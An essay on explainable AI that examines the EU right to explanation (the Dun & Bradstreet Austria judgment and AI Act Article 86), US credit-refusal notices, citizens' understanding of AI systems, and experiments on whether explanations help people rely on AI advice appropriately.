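European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person can be based solely on automated processing only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" about such decisions only in its preamble.

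The Court of Justice answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

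The company had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The new court also saw clear signs that the company's information was false, because the score it had sent her suggested very good credit.

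That court appointed an expert, who listed what CK should receive: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let her check this information, the company was also to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information European law required the company to disclose.

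The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and understandable to that person, and must let them tell which of their data the company used.

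A complex mathematical formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender would therefore not meet its legal duty to explain by sending an applicant a printout of its network's 10,400 weights. It also could not claim that its network is too complicated to explain, because the Court ruled that complexity does not remove the duty.

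For credit assessments like this one, the Court suggested an alternative close to the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. A national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. CK was also entitled to an explanation of any difference between the good score the company had sent her and the assessment that led to her being refused.

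This fits the view that explanation comes in degrees, since the applicant gets what she needs to contest the decision but not a full account. But the words "actually applied" support one of Rudin's complaints. If a company explains its network using a simpler model that imitates it but reaches the same result for different reasons, the company has not described the procedure it actually applied. The judgment does not discuss such methods, so courts will have to decide how closely an explanation must match the system.

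A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The same rule applies to information about other people, such as the expert's list of scores. Austria had a law that generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

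This arrangement partly solves the problem of the bank that picks convenient explanations, because someone independent can compare the explanation with the system. But that person needs time and expertise, and the applicant needs patience. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour.

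### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. They don't cover a loan officer's decision if she considers the network's output and then really makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is meant to cover such cases.

According to the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Act's right to an explanation applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's third annex, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear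 and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person refused by a machine without human involvement would still rely on the GDPR. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the article may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, is more positive about the article but says that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

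It is hard to say whether anyone can use the article yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the third annex. However, the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the right appears to have applied since August.

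This is doubtful because the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not apply to any of them before then. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed other provisions and chose not to postpone Article 86.

The second provision is harder for her to overcome. The European Union's amending regulation exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts the operators of every listed system in use today, at least for now. A bank could keep the exemption after December 2027 by leaving its system's design largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must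 comply by August 2030 in any case.

The text therefore supports the view that Article 86 already applies, but an applicant who relied on it against a bank today would probably face both arguments. The Act's separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them is in the postponed sections, so until those apply she may have a right to an explanation of the AI's role and not know that AI was used.

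### Credit refusals in the United States

American law takes a narrower and older approach. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Failing to reach the required score does not count as a specific reason.

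Under the official commentary on the rules, known as Regulation B, a lender must disclose the main factors that actually counted against her, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why they counted against her. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. She would not learn that two more years would have been enough, which is the sort of information the Court of Justice suggested could satisfy European law.

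The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages compare with the refused applicant's points as follows:

| | Income | Missed payments | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused applicant** | 5 | −3 | 1 |
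| **People who only just passed** | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| **All applicants** | 7 | −2 | 2 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant lost the most points on her missed payment (1.5) and none on income. Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on income (2 points). The lender could lawfully name either as the main reason, even though anyone can read its formula. SHAP gave conflicting explanations of a network because it also used different comparison groups, so some of that conflict would remain with a readable model.

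The American rule has advantages for someone who has been denied a loan. She gets the reasons, or at least notice that she can ask for them, without needing to know whether the lender used AI or to show that the decision was fully automated or the system high-risk. But the rule covers only credit, and the United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions. New York City's law on automated hiring, which Taylor cites, relies partly on auditing outcomes instead of explaining decisions.

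American lenders have used these notices to give reasons for refusals for about half a century, including refusals by human loan officers. That experience is relevant to Taylor's worry that a right to explanation would impose an unprecedented burden. But lenders have not had to justify the factors they use, and Taylor's objection is about that more demanding kind of explanation.

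## The view that an everyday understanding is enough for citizens

A right to an explanation helps only people who know that a decision has been made about them. Many people never find out that an AI system has assessed them, and many others have not yet had a decision to complain about. All of them still pay for the systems their governments buy and can vote against the politicians who bought them. One view is that these people need civic understanding, meaning non-technical knowledge of where and why AI is used, what data it uses, how well it works, who is responsible for it and how to object.

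Civic understanding differs from technical training. Burrell listed a lack of technical training among the causes of opacity, by which she mainly meant that few people can read code. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson et al., 2022) takes a broader view of what people lack.

### Four steps and a condition

The argument has four steps:

1. Citizens need to be able to notice when AI concerns them, judge whether its use is legitimate, object when it isn't, and hold someone to account.
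2. For this they have to know a system's purpose, its data, how well it performs, who is responsible for it and how to challenge it.
3. They can know all of that without knowing how the system works inside.
4. If someone does have to examine the inside, specialists can do it for everyone else, provided that others can check the specialists.

The first three steps are fairly easy to accept. A voter can decide whether her town should have speed cameras without knowing any optics. She would want to know where they stand, how often they photograph the wrong car, who gets the money and how to appeal against a fine. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* makes a similar distinction for AI, between "outward" transparency, which concerns how a system relates to its developers, its users and the media, and "functional" transparency, which concerns its inner workings. Outward transparency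 may be simple to achieve. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* defines something as transparent when a particular audience can get information that it understands and that is enough for its purpose. By that definition, a system could be transparent to voters even if its engineers found it opaque.

People take medicines and board aircraft with only an everyday understanding of how they work. A passenger can't explain the flight-control software, but she relies on engineers who can, on a regulator who can ground the fleet, and on accident investigators who don't work for the airline and publish what they find. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on experts can be more rational than working things out alone. A layperson can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert does. Experts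 depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work.

The layperson still needs a way to tell which experts to rely on. She can't assess an auditor's analysis of the lender's network, but she can ask who paid for it, what the auditor was free to examine, whether anyone else has repeated the work, and what happens to an auditor who gets it wrong. If the lender chose the auditor, decided what the auditor could see and kept the report secret, she has little reason to rely on it. The argument therefore doesn't support an opaque system that nobody independent has examined.

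*Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design Resources* (Kelley and Woodruff, 2023) compares AI literacy with financial literacy. Kelley and Woodruff, who work at Google and advise product teams on explanations, argue that people don't need to know everything that goes into a rise in interest rates, but should know what it does to their credit card, mortgage or student loan. Similarly, they say, people should know how to deal with AI and how it affects their lives, without having to master the technical details. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that the argument takes disclosure for granted, since financial literacy would be of little use to borrowers if lenders could keep the interest rate secret.

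### What to publish without opening the model

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, set out what organisations should make public so that people can judge an algorithm they can't follow. They point out that we can explain a chair by saying that its four legs keep it stable and its shaped seat makes it comfortable, without going into the physics of wood. For an algorithm, they think the organisation should publish the algorithm's goals, how the makers turned those goals into something a computer can measure, and how well the system did in tests. The organisation should also prove that it applies the same system to everyone.

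Their example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists. The goals are to prevent an attack, treat different groups fairly and avoid long delays. The vendor has to explain how it built these goals into the system. It might say that it counts letting in a terrorist as exactly as bad as turning away a harmless fan, and that it trained the system to get as many decisions right as possible.

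An example shows why the public should see that choice. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist. A system that lets everybody in makes one mistake, so it is right 99.998% of the time. A system that catches the terrorist but also turns away ten fans makes ten mistakes and gets a lower score. Anyone who reads the vendor's statement can object, without access to the network, that the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. Loi and colleagues add that campaigners might say the database of terrorists' faces reflects racial bias, and that ethicists might reject the vendor's definition of fairness, which in the example is equal error rates for each race and gender.

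Loi and colleagues think this information is better than explanations of single decisions for judging whether a system is acceptable. A counterfactual explanation leaves out why a fact should count, and it can also mislead. It can hide discrimination that works through a stand-in for race, such as postcodes. It can also make a system look unfair by showing that a loan decision would have gone the other way for someone of another race, when the makers included race to even out the errors between groups. Telling which of these is happening requires figures for many decisions.

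Loi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that if a system's goals and performance are justifiable, and the organisation applies it consistently, then every decision it produces is justified, including the mistaken ones. They borrow this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the shares people receive are just if they result from just institutions that are run consistently. In one of their examples, a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by random draw, but an official skips the draw for the head physician's son. The method was fair, but the hospital no longer applied it to everyone. Loi and colleagues add that an organisation can prove by technical means that it followed the same rules each time, even if nobody can understand the rules. In high-stakes uses, they also want the organisation to announce when it retrains a model and to justify the change.

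Design publicity is mainly about the model, but the model is only one part of the procedure people go through. When emergency operators tested a program that recognises cardiac arrests, they ignored its alerts, so its accuracy made no difference to patients. Human decisions can also make a fair model unfair in practice. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 families from each of two equally large groups. If officials clear 80 families from one group after a phone call but only 20 from the other, 80 innocent families in the second group remain under suspicion, compared with 20 in the first.

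A later account, value-based transparency, therefore covers the whole procedure, including the staff. The organisation lists everything that people value in the procedure, such as accuracy, privacy, human oversight and a chance to be heard. It defines each value, chooses a way to measure it, publishes the results, and explains what it did when two values conflicted. For the chance to be heard, it might report how many people contested a decision, how many succeeded, and how much harm the mistake had done them by then.

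Some evidence suggests that people value having a say in a decision separately from its outcome. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied groups who used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Learning how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but being able to discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. This doesn't show that the procedure was fairer, since people can feel heard and still get a bad outcome, but it does suggest that explaining the rules is a poor substitute for letting people influence the decision.

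Neither account determines which values should take priority. Nyrup argues in *Opening the black box* that transparency alone does not solve the problem of the values built into AI. Publishing those values at least gives people something definite to dispute.

### A list for one city's system

Amsterdam keeps a public register of the algorithms it uses. In April 2024, one entry described a system that estimated the chance that someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists. The city wrote that it used a random forest and had taken care not to fit the model too closely to old cases. It used SHAP to explain the scores to its staff. It planned to look for hidden discrimination during the pilot and trained staff not to trust the system too much.

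That is more than most organisations disclose, but all of it describes effort. The city gave no figure for accuracy and no evidence that the training or the SHAP explanations worked. A resident who read the entry could not tell whether the system was right six times in ten or nearly always. Combining the two accounts would give her a list more like this:

| Question | What the city would publish |
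|---|---|
| What is it for? | What problem the system addresses, and what happens to a home with a high score |
| What data does it use? | Which facts about homes and residents it takes into account, and where they come from |
| What counts as success? | How bad the city considers a needless inspection compared with a missed illegal rental |
| How well does it work? | How often inspectors find an illegal rental in the homes it selects and in homes chosen at random, with separate figures for different groups of residents |
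| What do staff do? | How often they overrule the system, and how often they are right to |
| Who is responsible? | The office in charge, the supplier, and any outsider who examined the system, with what that person was allowed to see |
| How can people object? | Where to complain, how long it takes, and how many complaints succeed |
| What has changed? | When the city retrained the system, and why |

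Suppose inspectors find illegal rentals in 300 of 1,000 homes that the system selects, and in 50 of 1,000 chosen at random. The system makes inspections six times as productive, but it sends officials to 700 innocent households. A resident can weigh these facts without knowing what a random forest is. The list also leaves out how much each fact counts towards the score, information a landlord could use to avoid inspection.

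### What two citizens' juries chose

It is hard to find out what informed citizens want, because most people have never had to choose between an accurate AI system and an explainable one. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that tried to inform people before asking what they wanted. The juries met for five days each in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Each juror received £500. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, jurors first heard four expert witnesses on subjects such as AI and data protection law, then two who argued opposing sides.

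The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding how to deal with offenders. In each case they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which facts mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave almost no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

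| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: full explanation** | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| **B: partial explanation** | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| **C: most accurate** | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One small group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors put less emphasis on accuracy in recruitment because there may be no single best person for a job, and they thought rejected applicants should learn how to do better. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and doubted that AI could judge something as complicated as whether a person would reoffend. Some wanted an explanation so that an officer and an offender could discuss the decision.

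The votes support the civic argument in one respect, because people with no special knowledge of AI distinguished sensibly between uses by asking about consequences, bias and responsibility. But in criminal justice, 28 of the 36 rejected the system that gave no reasons, although it was the most accurate. They needed only an everyday understanding to decide this, but they wanted people subject to the system's decisions to get more than that.

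Some features of the study may have affected the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for people with strokes. In the other two cases, the witnesses were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, and nobody spoke as a rejected applicant or an offender. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, whereas in practice a readable model may be as accurate as an unreadable one, or nearly so. The two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jury split evenly between all three systems. Both juries voted years before most people had used a chatbot.

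More recently, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, convened a jury of Brussels residents to discuss an AI system that would ration electricity during brownouts. They present such juries as an alternative to ethical principles that experts write without consulting the people affected. The subject suits a jury well because whether a dialysis patient, a bakery or a tram line should keep power is a question about priorities, and the residents know as much about those as the engineers do.

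### What the Dutch parents didn't know

A scandal in the Netherlands is a harder case for this argument. *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (Stamboliev, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program between 2013 and 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefit. The program treated people without Dutch nationality, or with a second one, as greater risks. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents and other carers and demanded money back. Families fell into poverty and broke up, many carers lost custody of their children, and some people killed themselves. The government eventually resigned.

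Would it have helped if the parents had understood the program? A full account of its calculations would have been useless to almost all of them. Other missing facts did much more damage:

- **The data:** if the authority had published a list of the facts it used, any journalist or lawyer could have seen nationality on it and objected.
- **The results:** figures on how many of the selected families had actually cheated, broken down by nationality, would have shown whom the errors were hurting.
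- **The grounds in each case:** a mother who had to repay thousands of euros needed to know which form or payment the authority thought was wrong. Officials reportedly told people who challenged the system that they could not see the data behind its results.

Civic understanding covers the first two. Dutch tax secrecy, which Stamboliev says made the program more opaque, would not have justified withholding them, since neither reveals anything about a particular taxpayer. But the third is a fact about one family, so although publishing the figures might have stopped the program, no parent would have learned from them how to clear her name.

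The claim that consistent use justifies every decision also fails when a decision rests on an avoidable error. Loi and colleagues excuse mistaken predictions because perfect information doesn't exist, or would be too expensive or too intrusive to collect. That excuses a lender whose formula refuses someone who would have repaid, but not if the refusal was due to a false record that the lender could have corrected. Civic understanding would not reveal such an error, so it has to supplement the right to an explanation of one's own decision rather than replace it.

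Some of the harm had little to do with the program. Officials interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit, and Stamboliev reports that the government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud. Someone who examined only the model would have missed both. Value-based transparency is more likely to reveal them because it includes what officials do with a score.

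Stamboliev's main point is that citizens should have a say before a public body starts using such a system, for example through a public vote or a trial run that they evaluate. A better explanation might have led Dutch officials to step in earlier, but Stamboliev suspects it would have changed little for the families, who had no power to stop the system. The Austrian employment service planned a program to recommend training and jobs, and early tests showed that it discriminated against women and people over 50. According to Stamboliev, it never went into use because journalists, campaigners and researchers opposed it. They had roughly the kind of information that the Dutch public lacked, and had it in time to act on it.

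### Thinking one understands

People may also think they understand enough when they don't. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how each device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower than before. The researchers called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

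This is a weaker objection to letting citizens decide how much they need to know than it first appears. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their knowledge of how things work much more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or the plots of films. Civic understanding consists largely of facts and procedures, such as what data a city uses and where to complain, and a person who doesn't know where to complain can usually tell that she doesn't.

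The illusion is a bigger problem for attempts to show laypeople how a model reasons. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave SHAP explanations of individual outputs to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested their understanding. A city that sent every resident a chart of SHAP values might therefore lead them to overestimate how well they understood the model.

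Unlike benefit claimants, people who use chatbots decide for themselves whether to believe an answer, perhaps many times a day. They can ask the chatbot how it reached the answer, but models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. Kelley and Woodruff give designers a list of 22 things that users of AI products may need to know, including how the company makes money, whether people monitor the system, and how the product marks results affected by missing or outdated data.

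Proponents of this view also stress timing. In one fictional example, a kayaker learns that a boating app has suspended her most profitable route for safety reasons. At that moment she needs the reason and a way to contest it, and a lesson on machine learning would only get in her way. She should have learned earlier what kinds of mistakes the app tends to make. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from designers who found the material useful in workshops, which doesn't show that users understand more.

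*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026) gives reason for caution. In the study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who scored higher on AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. The study doesn't show that literacy caused the overconfidence, because people who are comfortable with AI may differ in other ways.

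An everyday understanding of AI, such as knowing that chatbots make mistakes, can help people decide when to check an answer, but it isn't enough for them to tell whether the answer is right. To judge an answer about tenancy law, for example, a tenant needs to know some tenancy law or have a reliable source to compare it with.

### Who has to do the work

If organisations only have to publish information, they can blame citizens for not reading it. The British jurors had five paid days and a team of experts to help them, but a parent with two jobs and a benefit claim has no time to study error rates. Stamboliev warns of a related danger, that AI literacy will be reduced to training in technical skills and leave out questions of power, as media education often was.

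The civic argument can answer part of this. It requires only that some people read the lists, such as journalists, unions, patient groups and lawyers, and that they can get a bad system changed. But publication then has to be compulsory, because organisations with embarrassing figures are the least likely to volunteer them. Someone with the power to suspend a system must also have a duty to respond to what readers find.

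European law on AI literacy does not go that far, and the EU weakened it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording of Article 4. Organisations that supply or use AI systems previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. They now only have to take measures to "support the development" of it, and the article states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

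The European Union explained in the recitals to the amending regulation that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The new Article 4 requires the European Commission and the member states to help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The recitals also mention European frameworks for teaching AI literacy to citizens and schoolchildren, but only as something the authorities could take into account.

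The Act's definition of AI literacy includes affected people, who should have the skills and knowledge to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. But the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who work with a system on the organisation's behalf. Organisations have to consider the people they use the system on when they plan the training, but they don't have to teach those people anything. A benefits office can therefore comply by training its caseworkers, even if no claimant learns what the system does.

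## Do explanations help professionals decide better?

Even well-trained caseworkers in a benefits office must decide in each case whether to follow the system. People who think tested reliability is enough largely overlook this step, because they judge a system by how often its outputs are right. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that this is the wrong measure even for someone who cares only about outcomes. In most serious decisions, a person decides whether to act on the system's output, so a correct output doesn't help a patient if her doctor ignores it.

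### How a good system can lead to bad decisions

A formula shows how much accuracy can get lost on the way:

final accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × how often the person then ends up right) + (share of cases where the AI is wrong × how often the person then ends up right)

Suppose an AI system is right in 86% of cases. The person using it is right 65% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The person's overall accuracy is then 0.86 × 0.65 + 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.615, or 61.5%, far below the AI's own 86%.

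Of the 38.5% of decisions that are wrong, about 30 percentage points come from rejecting correct outputs (under-reliance) and only about 8 from accepting wrong ones (over-reliance). Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which is harder than being generally trusting or generally cautious. If the person in the example still caught 40% of the AI's mistakes, she would have to accept more than 93% of its correct outputs just to match the accuracy of the AI alone. That threshold rises with the AI's accuracy, to about 98% if the AI were right in 95% of cases.

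If an explanation helps a doctor tell the system's good advice from its bad advice, it improves outcomes. Defenders of tested reliability care about outcomes, so they should accept this argument from people who want explanations. But experiments are needed to show whether explanations do help.

### Hotel reviews, job applications and drug doses

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. For half the participants, the program also used LIME to highlight the words that had counted most towards the verdict.

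| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before seeing the advice** | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Right after seeing the advice** | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| **Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong** | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The highlighting made people more willing to accept good advice, and the small drop in the last row could easily be due to chance. This result is encouraging for explanations, but modest. People who saw the highlighting gained about 2.5 points from the advice and the others lost about 1.5, but the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

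In the same experiment, Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, although its accuracy on reviews in general was 86%. Anyone who always followed its advice would have scored 50%. Buijsman cites the 86% figure to show that people waste good advice, since participants who got the advice without an explanation did no better for having it. But they had little to gain from it, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy people lose by ignoring good advice.

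An experiment with professional recruiters is better evidence of that. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 of them to go through 44 applications each for a software job and pick the people to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer for each one. Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI system and knew roughly how accurate it was. These were the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

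| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% |
| 75% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 84.8% |

Recruiters who knew that their system was almost never wrong still overruled it about 15% of the time. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that those with the 85% accurate system made decisions that were more than ten points less accurate than the system's own.

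The study offers only thin evidence for the claim it is better known for, that good AI makes people careless and so leads to worse decisions than mediocre AI. The one-point gap between the two imperfect systems could well be chance, and the difference was borderline even on a second measure that took account of how confident recruiters were. The evidence on effort is clearer. Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% system spent no extra time.

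Collins draws the opposite conclusion to Buijsman's, arguing that if people make a good system worse, we should take them out of simple prediction tasks and let the system decide. This is hard to fault for the recruiters' task, because the right answers were known and the system got more of them than the recruiters did. But few serious decisions are like that. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done, European law restricts fully automated decisions about people, and someone has to notice if a system gets worse when conditions change. Where a person has to stay involved, we still need to work out how to help them.

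Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI but did not test explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure in 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had no help in some cases. In others, they saw what colleagues had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or that dose together with the facts about the patient that had influenced it most.

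Compared with no help, the AI suggestion alone changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation changed them by 85. For the other drug, the average change was the same with and without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and some thought the listed facts made no physiological sense. Their ratings were unrelated to whether they followed the explained advice, which is one more reason to distrust such ratings.

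Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured how much the AI changed doctors' doses, not whether the changes were improvements. An explanation that made doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less could leave the average change the same. It seems clear that AI advice does influence doctors' decisions. In a later simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

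*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed experiments on AI explanations and found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found no significant difference between decisions made with explained and unexplained AI advice.

Defenders of tested reliability might suggest telling people how accurate the system is instead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that this helped people more than heat maps did. That makes sense, because people can learn from an accuracy figure, but not from a heat map, how often the advice is right. But people seem to adjust too little to such figures. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, people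 who believed a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who believed it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Some explanations have worked. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, started from the idea that people weigh whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If an explanation doesn't make an answer faster to check, most people won't bother with it.

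To test this, they gave 340 people mazes with four possible exits and an AI suggestion that was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the highlighting accepted fewer wrong exits and were right more often overall. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size from scratch.

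Further experiments supported this account:

- **Written directions:** another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), and they accepted wrong exits as often as people with no explanation. The information was the same, but it took much more work to use.
- **Obvious errors:** for 15 people, the line turned blue once it had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.
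- **Higher rewards:** people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

The AI in these experiments was simulated and gave right and wrong answers on a schedule, so the highlighted line could not have described how any real model reasoned. The line helped because it was evidence about the maze. Fok and Weld likewise conclude from their review that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

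This explains many of the earlier failures. Suppose a loan officer reads that income counted 25 points against an applicant and a missed payment counted 20. Even if these numbers describe the network perfectly, the officer can't tell from them whether the applicant would repay. A heat map is somewhat more useful to a radiologist, who can look at the marked spot on the scan and judge it for herself. A program that names the court decision behind its answer is more useful still, because a lawyer can read the decision.

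The maze example also doesn't fully support either side of the dispute between reliability and reasons. Rudin objected that after-the-fact explanations may misdescribe the model, but that wouldn't matter in the maze, because a person can see whether the line reaches the exit, however the system found it. But people needed more than an accuracy figure. If they had known only that the AI was right 80% of the time, they couldn't have identified the mazes it got wrong.

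Explanations can also help in ways other than making the AI easier to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) had 264 people look for the shortest route through a network of weighted connections and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. Each participant got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions. Buijsman groups this study with the maze experiments as a case of explanations that made the AI easier to check, but a partial explanation leaves people more to do, as de Jong and colleagues intended.

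In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely think about each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. "Cognitive forcing" means designing the task so that people have to think about each one. *Does More Advice Help?* notes that this can also make people doubt good advice. De Jong and colleagues, who built on the 2021 paper, found that the effect of partial explanations varied with how much people enjoy hard thinking and how difficult the task was.

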